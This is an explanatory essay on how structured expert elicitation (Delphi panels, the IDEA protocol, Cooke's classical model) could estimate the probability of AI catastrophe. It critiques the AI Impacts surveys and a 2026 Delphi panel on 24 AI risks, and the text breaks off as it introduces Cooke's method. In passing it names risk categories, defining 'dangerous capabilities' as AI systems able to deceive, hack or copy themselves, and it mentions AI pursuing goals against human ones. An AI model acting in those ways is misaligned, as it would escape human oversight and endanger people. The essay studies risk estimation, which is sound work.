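# Structured multidisciplinary expert elicitation of the probability of AI catastrophe

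## What would make an estimate of AI extinction risk defensible?

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence causes the death of all, or nearly all, humans. There are no past cases from which to calculate it, so existing estimates are judgments. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards, meaning threats of human extinction or civilisational collapse. Every source on AI they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

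Most published estimates come from asking members of one field, usually machine learning, for a single percentage. Volcanologists, nuclear engineers and climate scientists have been estimating the probabilities of rare events for much longer, and some of them use expert elicitation, a more formal, documented procedure for getting experts' probability judgments about quantities that can't be measured before the estimate is needed. An elicitation can include several disciplines, require experts to exchange reasons, or score them on questions with known answers.

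Whether structured elicitation would give a better estimate of AI extinction risk depends on whether "better" means more accurate or more defensible. Estimates are accurate if they match what happens, and nobody will ever compile that record for extinction. An estimate is defensible if a sceptic can see where it came from and the obvious objections have been answered. An estimate can have either quality without the other.

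### Probability without repetition

A probability of extinction can only be a degree of belief, which is the subjective or Bayesian sense of "probability". It cannot be measured as a frequency, the way the chance of throwing a six can, by throwing a die many times and counting the sixes.

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, supplied an example in September 2026. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are compatible. Imagine an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red. Someone who finds a blind draw of a red ball exactly as likely as the catastrophe has a degree of belief of 10%. Someone who finds the red ball likelier has a lower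 one, and the questioner can take red balls out until the two seem level. No measurement has to stand behind the answer. (For ordinary events a bet would do the same job, but a bet on extinction never pays out. Beard and colleagues note that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, can only ask its users to forecast extinction "in good faith".)

Degrees of belief still have to obey rules. Nobody can consistently give extinction within a century a higher probability than extinction at any time. New evidence has to move the number according to Bayes' theorem, which in its shortest form is

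odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose two people agree that some piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. One starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) and ends at about 3%. The other starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and ends at about 43%. They agree completely about the evidence and remain far apart. In most sciences further evidence would wear the difference away, but as Beard and colleagues point out, evidence on existential risk is so sparse that the starting points keep an outsized influence.

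A person's probability for a single event is almost impossible to prove wrong, but a large set of their probabilities can be tested, because about one in ten of the events to which they give 10% should occur. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and checking it is the main way to test whether someone's probabilities deserve attention.

### What an elicitation does with an opinion

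In an elicitation, an analyst writes a question precise enough that different experts will read it the same way, chooses the experts, and briefs them on probability. The analyst then records their answers and reasons, and combines the answers using a pooling rule such as the mean or median.

How experts are questioned can matter more than the formula used to combine their estimates. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished elicitation in which David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills 1 billion people. The specialists tended to dismiss the idea. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why such a disease could not exist, then had them work out what properties it would need. After that, all but one gave usable answers that agreed reasonably well. The remaining specialist still called the event impossible, but now gave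 the reason that public health responses would always be good enough. An online form would probably have collected only zeros. The specialists also refused to let Manheim quote them, because they thought that even discussing such events could hurt their reputations.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures for AI come from a much simpler design, the single-field survey, which asks members of one discipline for their probability of the whole outcome, without discussion or scoring. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran its first such survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026.

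Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the details of that latest edition. AI Impacts e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents to the general extinction question estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"; their mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In the newsletter essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the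 quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and takes them as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the general question in the 2023 edition had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers. The median therefore doubled in a year, while the mean rose by about two points. The doubling probably overstates the change, because people favour round numbers when answering such questions and only 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or above. If about one in a hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead, the pooled median would have been lower too. The spread of answers is a more reliable finding. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

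### What the percentages are percentages of

"Extinction or disempowerment" includes futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. A consistent respondent would therefore give extinction alone a probability no higher than their answer to this question, so the 10% median is an upper limit on the median probability of extinction. How far below 10% that probability lies can't be determined from the answers.

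Other studies define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected judgments from 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and covers the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters and later measures their accuracy, asked in spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That is roughly 800 million people, about 800 times the first study's death threshold.

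Over the same period, a consistent person's probability of extinction can't exceed their probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies, which can't exceed their probability of at least a million deaths. Disempowerment and a $100 billion loss can't be ranked this way because neither requires any deaths. Studies also cover different periods, such as five years, a decade, a century or no limit at all, so two studies can both report 10% for different outcomes over different periods.

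### Objections to the survey

A machine-learning author who answers the extinction question has to judge much more than machine learning. For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a system capable of it, the system has to act against human interests or be misused by a person, companies and governments have to fail to stop it, and a disease, a war or a collapse of infrastructure has to reach nearly everyone. Respondents know a lot about building systems and something about how systems misbehave. The other steps fall within the expertise of political scientists, virologists and power-grid engineers, few of whom publish at NeurIPS. Respondents' knowledge of AI also has gaps. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts with strong machine-learning skills had had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Portfolio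 adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

The answers also change with the wording of the question. AI Impacts assigns its three versions of the extinction question at random. One is general, another adds "within the next 100 years", and the third asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. The third should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, reports that the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version.

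The effect is far larger for questions about timing. In the December 2024 edition, respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey have no clear explanation for the 56-year gap. It also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. That result is consistent with a 10% probability, since people can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else, but a newspaper could use it to support the opposite headline.

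AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods fairly points out that in 2023 all three versions of the extinction question gave a median of 5% or 10%, so "at least 5%" does not depend on the choice of version. But all three use the same description of the outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to that description, and comparing the versions cannot answer the objection.

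Nonresponse could also bias the estimate, since nine in ten of the people invited to take part in the latest edition declined. In an online discussion reproduced in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical case in which researchers who worry about the risk are three times as likely to reply as those who do not. If 40% of respondents then gave a probability of 10% or more, the true share might be about 20%. In general, if the true share of worried researchers is *p*, their share among the replies is 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*). On the same assumption, the 51% in the December 2024 edition would correspond to a true share of about 26%, and the median would fall below 10%.

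There is decent evidence against a bias that large, though it comes from the 2023 edition, when 15% replied. The invitation spoke only of "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts also compared those who replied with those who did not. Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions; people who had studied in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. So the biases that AI Impacts could measure do not all push the number up. For a sense of what self-selection can look like, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the question to the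 audience of an event on the subject at Harvard University. The mean before the event was 50.5%. (Slightly different wording, preset answer ranges and the passage of two years may account for part of the difference.)

The last weakness, which has no such reply, is that nobody checks whether the respondents are good at forecasting. The survey gives a researcher with an excellent record of predicting AI progress the same weight as one with a terrible record. The group's forecasts have also been unstable. The year by which it gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Part of the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023 may come from AI Impacts widening its sample from two venues to six, but ChatGPT was also released between those editions. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough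 estimates and to respond with more dedicated analysis. It makes a more modest case for the survey, that it refuted the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey is sufficient for that purpose.

### Cooke's principles and four tests

Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, argued in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that expert judgment can serve as scientific data if the people collecting it accept some of the discipline of measurement. He set out four principles. Accountability means that reviewers can inspect all the data, including the experts' names and assessments, and reproduce the result. Neutrality means that the method of combining and evaluating answers encourages experts to state their true opinions. Fairness means that analysts do not judge the experts before processing their assessments. Empirical control means that the assessments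 are subject to some check against observed facts.

Applied to AI extinction, these principles lead to four tests of whether an estimate is defensible:

- Traceability: can a reader trace the number to reasons and to people?
- Competence: does each judgment come from someone who knows that particular matter?
- Checking: has anyone compared the experts' judgment with facts?
- Robustness: does the result survive other reasonable design choices?

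Traceability here means accountability. Practitioners of Cooke's method usually publish the list of experts and the individual answers, but only reviewers can see who gave which answer. Traceability doesn't require publicly attaching a name to every percentage, which would have driven off Manheim's specialists. Checking means empirical control, which Cooke's method provides by scoring experts on questions from their field to which the analysts know the answers.

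Competence is harder to derive from Cooke's principles, which largely assume that the participants are experts on the question. But when a question spans fields from software to virology, choosing experts from a single discipline prejudges whose judgment counts on every step, which the fairness principle should rule out. Robustness extends neutrality from the experts to the analyst. If a different wording, panel or pooling rule would have changed the answer greatly, then the analyst has partly chosen the answer, intentionally or not. The choice of panel matters here because AI experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for their measured accuracy on short-range questions) give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe.

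### How Beard, Rowe and Fox rated the methods

Beard and colleagues assessed which methods suit the study of existential risk, a broader question than these tests address. They rated ten methods from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty is how well it handles what remains unknown. Accessibility is whether a small research group can carry it out, and utility is how far the results help with policy and communication. An asterisk marks the ratings they were less confident in.

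| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapting large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
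| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

They did not name a single best method, but Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and enhanced solicitation came out best overall. All three are hard for small groups to carry out. Enhanced solicitation, their term for procedures that try to improve experts' answers through training, questioning or discussion, does better than the plain opinion survey on everything except accessibility. They singled out AI as a subject where a structured approach would be valuable, because unstructured surveys were so common there.

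The review rates weighted aggregation, the family that includes Cooke's method, below an ordinary survey on rigour. This looks odd, because the review also cites several studies in which Cooke's method predicted better than simple averaging. The rating is lower because extinction is unprecedented, so nobody can score experts on their skill at predicting it, and skill at short-range prediction may not carry over. That is a serious objection to using the method here, but it applies equally to ordinary surveys, which don't score respondents' predictive skill at all.

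The ratings are also informal judgments, and no one has tested them against outcomes. They are more useful for identifying what each method lacks than for ranking the methods. Estimates can still differ widely when a model replaces opinion. In one of the review's examples, two analyses of the risk that laboratory research on influenza causes a pandemic used the same toy model, which multiplies a short chain of probabilities, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

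### The main designs

In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts debate their differences directly, then give separate final estimates with no pressure to agree. Cooke's classical model weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers. Link-by-link models, such as fault trees and Bayesian networks, split the route to catastrophe into steps so that the relevant experts can estimate each one. An assessment body, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is a standing organisation that recruits scientists to review the published evidence for governments and state how confident they are in it.

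## How does a Delphi panel work, and what did one find about AI?

A Delphi panel lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Dalkey's *Delphi* defined it as a set of procedures for "eliciting and refining the opinions of a group of people".

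The Delphi method was first used to study nuclear war. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an experiment they had run about ten years earlier. They asked seven experts (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires. Between rounds, the researchers shared information that panel members had requested and arguments they had raised. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, but by the end the highest was about twice the lowest.

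The experiment showed that the procedure could bring experts from different fields much closer to agreement. Nobody ever found out whether the panel was right, so the experiment couldn't show that the experts' views had become more accurate.

### A round, step by step

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Group members do not learn who gave which answer. Between rounds, they get controlled feedback, usually a statistical summary of the previous round. The group's final opinion is a statistic, such as the median, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement.

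In the first round, each expert answers alone. In RAND's laboratory experiments, participants sat in separate cubicles, according to INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*. The organisers then calculate the median and the interquartile range (the range containing the middle half of the answers). They send both to all the experts, usually with the experts' reasons but not their names. Each expert then keeps or changes their answer, and the cycle repeats.

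*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version with four questionnaires in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer is outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. This is sensible because a person with an extreme answer may know something the others don't. But writing a defence takes effort, and an expert can avoid it by moving inside the range, which looks to the organisers the same as being persuaded.

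Suppose five experts put the probability of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.6%. The others read the reasoning of the expert who said 40%, and in the next round the answers are 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 15%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has dropped to 6.6%. The panel now appears to agree much more, but if the expert who said 40% was the only one who understood the problem, the mean has become less accurate.

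### What anonymity removes and what it leaves

In an ordinary meeting, people defer to the most senior or most fluent speaker, and they are reluctant to abandon a position they have just defended in front of colleagues. The anonymity of a Delphi panel removes most of this pressure. A junior researcher can disagree with a famous one without knowing who it is, and either can change position without the others noticing.

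Anonymity does not stop people from following the majority. *Judgment Change During Delphi-Like Procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found that the majority's opinion strongly influenced the minority even when the majority was wrong, whether participants saw only statistics or also saw written reasons. Feedback also can't correct an error that everybody shares. An expert who learns that most of the panel disagrees has some reason to reconsider, but that reason is much weaker than it looks if the others have read the same papers and made the same mistake.

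The organisers also keep a lot of influence, because they write the question, pick the panel, and decide how to summarise the comments. Panellists drop out between rounds. If those who disagree with the group are the most likely to leave, the remaining answers will converge even if nobody changes their mind.

### Agreement and accuracy

To test accuracy, researchers need questions with answers they can look up. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported a series of RAND experiments that asked participants, mostly university students, for facts of the kind found in an almanac. The spread of answers narrowed from round to round, and the group's median moved closer to the truth more often than not. Face-to-face discussion tended to make group estimates less accurate.

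"More often than not" still leaves many cases in which the group's agreement increased but its accuracy stayed the same or fell. Later reviewers have disagreed about how much the method adds. In *An Evaluation of Delphi*, Woudenberg (1991) found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and concluded that panels reached consensus mainly because members felt pressure to conform to the statistics they were shown.

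Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reached a more favourable verdict by counting experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than a plain average of answers from people who never interacted; they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures, and warned that it is hard to generalise from typical laboratory versions because they differ from the original method. The counts also don't show the size of the differences, so 12 to two could reflect a large advantage or a small, consistent one.

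The best explanation for why accuracy improves between rounds is that people who know more tend to change their answers less. When the poorly informed move towards the group and the well-informed stay put, the average becomes more accurate. Consistent with this, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that participants with better first-round forecasts changed them least, and that accuracy rose over the rounds when participants saw feedback but not when they simply answered again. How confident participants felt was unrelated to how much they changed their forecasts, which is a reason for caution in subjects where many people are confident.

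Later tests of Delphi have found modest gains in accuracy. For *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) gave 227 people ten factual questions and found no statistically significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi was as accurate as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than a plain average of separate answers.

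So a Delphi panel is probably somewhat better than a plain average, at least when its members know useful things that the others don't. This is often true of almanac questions, where one person remembers a country's population, another knows its area, and the feedback lets each benefit from what the other knows. It is only partly true of AI extinction. A virologist and a machine-learning researcher do know different things, but much of what the panel would need to know is unknown to everyone, and more rounds of feedback won't change that.

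### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman and colleagues in Australia developed the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi that doesn't press experts to agree. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes the four steps that give the protocol its name. Experts first *investigate* the question and answer it privately. They then see everyone's anonymized answers and *discuss* them with a facilitator, who asks what evidence might support the high and low answers and checks that everyone has read the question the same way. Each expert then *estimates* again in private. Finally, the analysts *aggregate* the second-round answers, often by taking the mean.

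The protocol also has its own way of asking about a quantity, such as next year's losses from cybercrime:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

People who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they later set limits, so experts using IDEA consider both extremes first. The fourth question lets experts choose an interval they find natural, which analysts then stretch or shrink to make it comparable with other experts' intervals. To convert an interval to 80% confidence, they multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 and divide by the stated confidence percentage. Suppose an expert gives a low of $10 billion, a best guess of $20 billion and a high of $60 billion, with 60% confidence.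 The lower distance grows from $10 billion to $13.3 billion and the upper one from $40 billion to $53.3 billion, so the 80% interval runs from $6.7 billion to $73.3 billion.

IDEA uses only the first three parts when experts estimate the probability of a single event. The event will either happen or not, so nobody can observe whether a "true" probability lies inside the interval. An IDEA question about extinction would therefore omit the part that makes the intervals comparable.

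Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups and asked them about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then waited for the outcomes. Pooled group judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. A good part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which no amount of averaging can fix. (Researchers have since run IDEA panels on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and others have simulated Delphi panels with language models.)

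### A panel on 24 AI risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk appeared in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran three online rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

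The researchers found panelists in four ways. They e-mailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached people through professional networks, and posted a public form where experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. No response rate exists for the other two. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

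The panel was a broader group than the machine-learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions panelists from the Korean and British AI safety institutes, as well as government policymakers and risk managers from banks and other large companies. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at a university. Only nine people worked for a company developing the most advanced AI.

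The panel rated 24 categories of risk from an existing catalogue, including toxic content, loss of privacy and AI that pursues its own goals. The researchers asked each panelist to rate only the risks in which they claimed expertise. The number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, a specialist spread 100 points across five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years. On the scale for deaths, "substantial" meant 1 to 99, "severe" meant up to 1 million, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million or a threat to humanity's existence. For discrimination by AI systems, one specialist put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, the average severity is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. The points on level 5 are the specialist's probability of catastrophe,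 which was zero in this case.

Specialists did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments would carry on without further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the later rounds, panelists saw histograms of the group's answers, the anonymous comments, and a summary of those comments. In the published example, a language model wrote the summary.

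### What the panel estimated

Under business as usual, the specialists' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity, reordered here by probability of catastrophe:

| Risk | Self-declared specialists | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
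| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to deceive, hack, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system itself or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, the focus of most discussions of extinction, was not among the top five. The estimated probability that it would cause a catastrophe was about 17% without mitigations and 9% with them.

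The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the panel's answers and recalculates the average. They estimate how much the average would vary across panels of similar people, but don't measure whether such people are wrong about AI. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a similar panel might have produced a count other than 18 risks. The researchers call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

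Specialists rated every risk as less severe on average with mitigations than without, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. All 24 reductions were statistically significant, but they are weak evidence about how well mitigations work. The same specialists rated both scenarios, and hardly anyone would claim that sensible precautions make things worse. The specialists also had to imagine the precautions themselves, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short. One panelist noticed that the reductions were about five percentage points and wondered how much of that came from a preference for round numbers.

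Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental harm estimate comes from the smallest group, which had 34 specialists. The paper says all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, but that count includes harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no category for such harm, the specialists were confused about what they were rating, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts, so the claim should probably cover only the 23 risks that the scale could measure.

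### Movement between rounds

The paper reports the final results but not how far answers moved from one round to the next, which is an odd omission for a Delphi study. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether three rounds produced a different answer from the one a single questionnaire would have given in September. The researchers have put their data online, so other people may be able to calculate the movement between rounds.

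The supplement prints several comments per risk, and some describe a change of mind. One panelist raised their rating of education's vulnerability from minimal to high after reading that schools and universities vary widely in their ability to oversee AI tools. Another decided that governments and regulators bear high responsibility for AI that works worse for some groups than for others, because only they can impose binding standards. A third concluded that the other experts were underestimating the danger of relying on AI, and raised several ratings, moving away from the group.

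At least eight of the printed comments describe raising a rating of vulnerability or responsibility, and clear reductions are hard to find. Only one comment describes new severity scores. That panelist rescored competitive dynamics after reading the other comments and deciding that severe harms could be traced back to racing. Several other panelists write that they kept their earlier numbers. The researchers picked the printed comments for clarity and distinct arguments, so they are a poor guide to the whole panel. They do show that some panelists read the reasons others gave and responded to them, as they are meant to in a Delphi panel.

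In the second and third rounds, the form already contained each panelist's previous answers, which probably reduced how much the answers changed. This saved time and made leaving them alone the easiest option. It also protects dissenters from drifting towards the majority, but an unchanged answer may reflect a lack of time rather than conviction.

The panel did not converge on the probability of catastrophe. The paper reports that specialists disagreed most sharply about severity when deciding how many points to put on the worst level. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record, than about risks such as cybercrime, which has one. The researchers set no threshold for consensus on severity and reported averages instead. This is the right choice, but it means that "experts judged the probability to be 21.5%" refers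 to an average, and few of the experts may hold that view.

### Why these aren't probabilities of extinction

A specialist who assigned points to catastrophe could have meant any of ten kinds of harm. These included more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, several countries losing power, a global loss of privacy and a worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers acknowledge that these harms are not equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be grouped with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million.

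The financial threshold is the biggest problem. The researchers set it at $10 billion in a trial with six experts, then raised it when they learned that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Several panelists thought the new threshold, $100 billion over five years, was still too low. A specialist in cyberattacks wrote that attacks involving AI already cause more than $20 billion in damage a year, and others said the same about scams. A specialist in employment noted that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year of work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where humanity flourishes. A specialist in misalignment, using the same five-level scale, described an AI system creating a virus that kills everyone.

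These readings could shift the averages a lot. Suppose 10 of the 84 specialists in weapons and cyberattacks thought the threshold had already been passed and gave catastrophe all 100 points, while the other 74 gave it 10. The average would be about 21%, as the panel reported. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether the panel was split like this or everyone thought there was a one in five chance of a million deaths.

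Some panelists were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One asked whether to count all the harm done with AI's involvement, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The two totals could differ greatly for cybercrime, which was expensive long before language models.

Nor can anyone add up the 24 results to get an overall probability of catastrophe. The researchers did not ask for a joint probability, and the risks overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks always struck together, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be that of the likeliest risk, 21.5%. If they were independent, with 18 risks at exactly 10% and the other six at 5%, it would be

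1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

Both calculations use the panel's 24 averages, but neither makes a realistic assumption. Those averages are compatible with a probability of catastrophe anywhere from seriously worrying to almost 100%.

The panel's average is at most a very loose upper limit on the probability of extinction by 2030, since extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the threshold requires. The answers set no limit on the probability of extinction after 2030.

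### Self-selection and calibration

The researchers describe the results as a summary of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and note that the panelists are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Specialists may also be especially worried about their own subject, which was the only one this panel rated. Earlier research has found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. These tendencies would all push the estimates up.

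The researchers argue, however, that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Everyone on the panel also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, which partly checks whether specialists inflated their own subject. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Three of the five risks that specialists rated most severe therefore also worried the panel as a whole. This supports the specialists' ranking more than their percentages, since a panel can agree on the order of the risks while overestimating every one of them.

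The panelists may not have been very specialised. According to the supplement's totals, they claimed expertise in an average of 8.4 risks each, and nobody tested these claims. The panel covered more disciplines than a machine-learning survey, but everyone on it had qualified through work on AI risk. A power-grid engineer who had never worked on AI would have been ineligible, however much they knew about how long a blackout would last.

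The paper's own comparison with forecasters is less reassuring than it first appears. It calls the panel's judgments broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but an order of magnitude either side of 20% runs from 2% to certainty. The platform question it cites also has different thresholds, at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. (Forecasting tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, which the researchers attribute to the much higher threshold.)

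Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, modestly described the results to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* as "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". The design suits that purpose because it yields a ranking and a large collection of reasons that readers can inspect. Most of the panelists are also co-authors of the paper, although nobody can match their names to their answers. David Manheim, whose disease specialists had refused to let him quote them, is one of the co-authors.

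For future studies, the researchers propose following the same experts over time, reweighting the sample to represent different groups better, and asking experts who disagree to work out why together. Following the same people to 2030 would let someone compare their estimates with recorded deaths and losses, if investigators could agree on which ones AI had caused. So far, nobody has tested the panel's members on questions with known answers, a weakness the panel shares with the AI Impacts surveys.

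## How does Cooke's classical model weight experts, and does the weighting help?

Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, and its name comes from its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing. Each expert answers target questions, which are the reason for the study, and seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. Scores on the seed questions determine each expert's weight on the target questions.

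Analysts had used the method in more than 100 panels by the time Colson and Cooke reviewed it in *Expert Elicitation* (2018). Subjects have included nuclear safety, civil aviation, and the eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995.

### Percentiles and seed questions

Experts in a classical-model study state a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. An expert who answered 50, 150 and 600 would be claiming a 5% chance that the number was 50 or lower, an even chance that it was 150 or lower, and a 5% chance that it was above 600.

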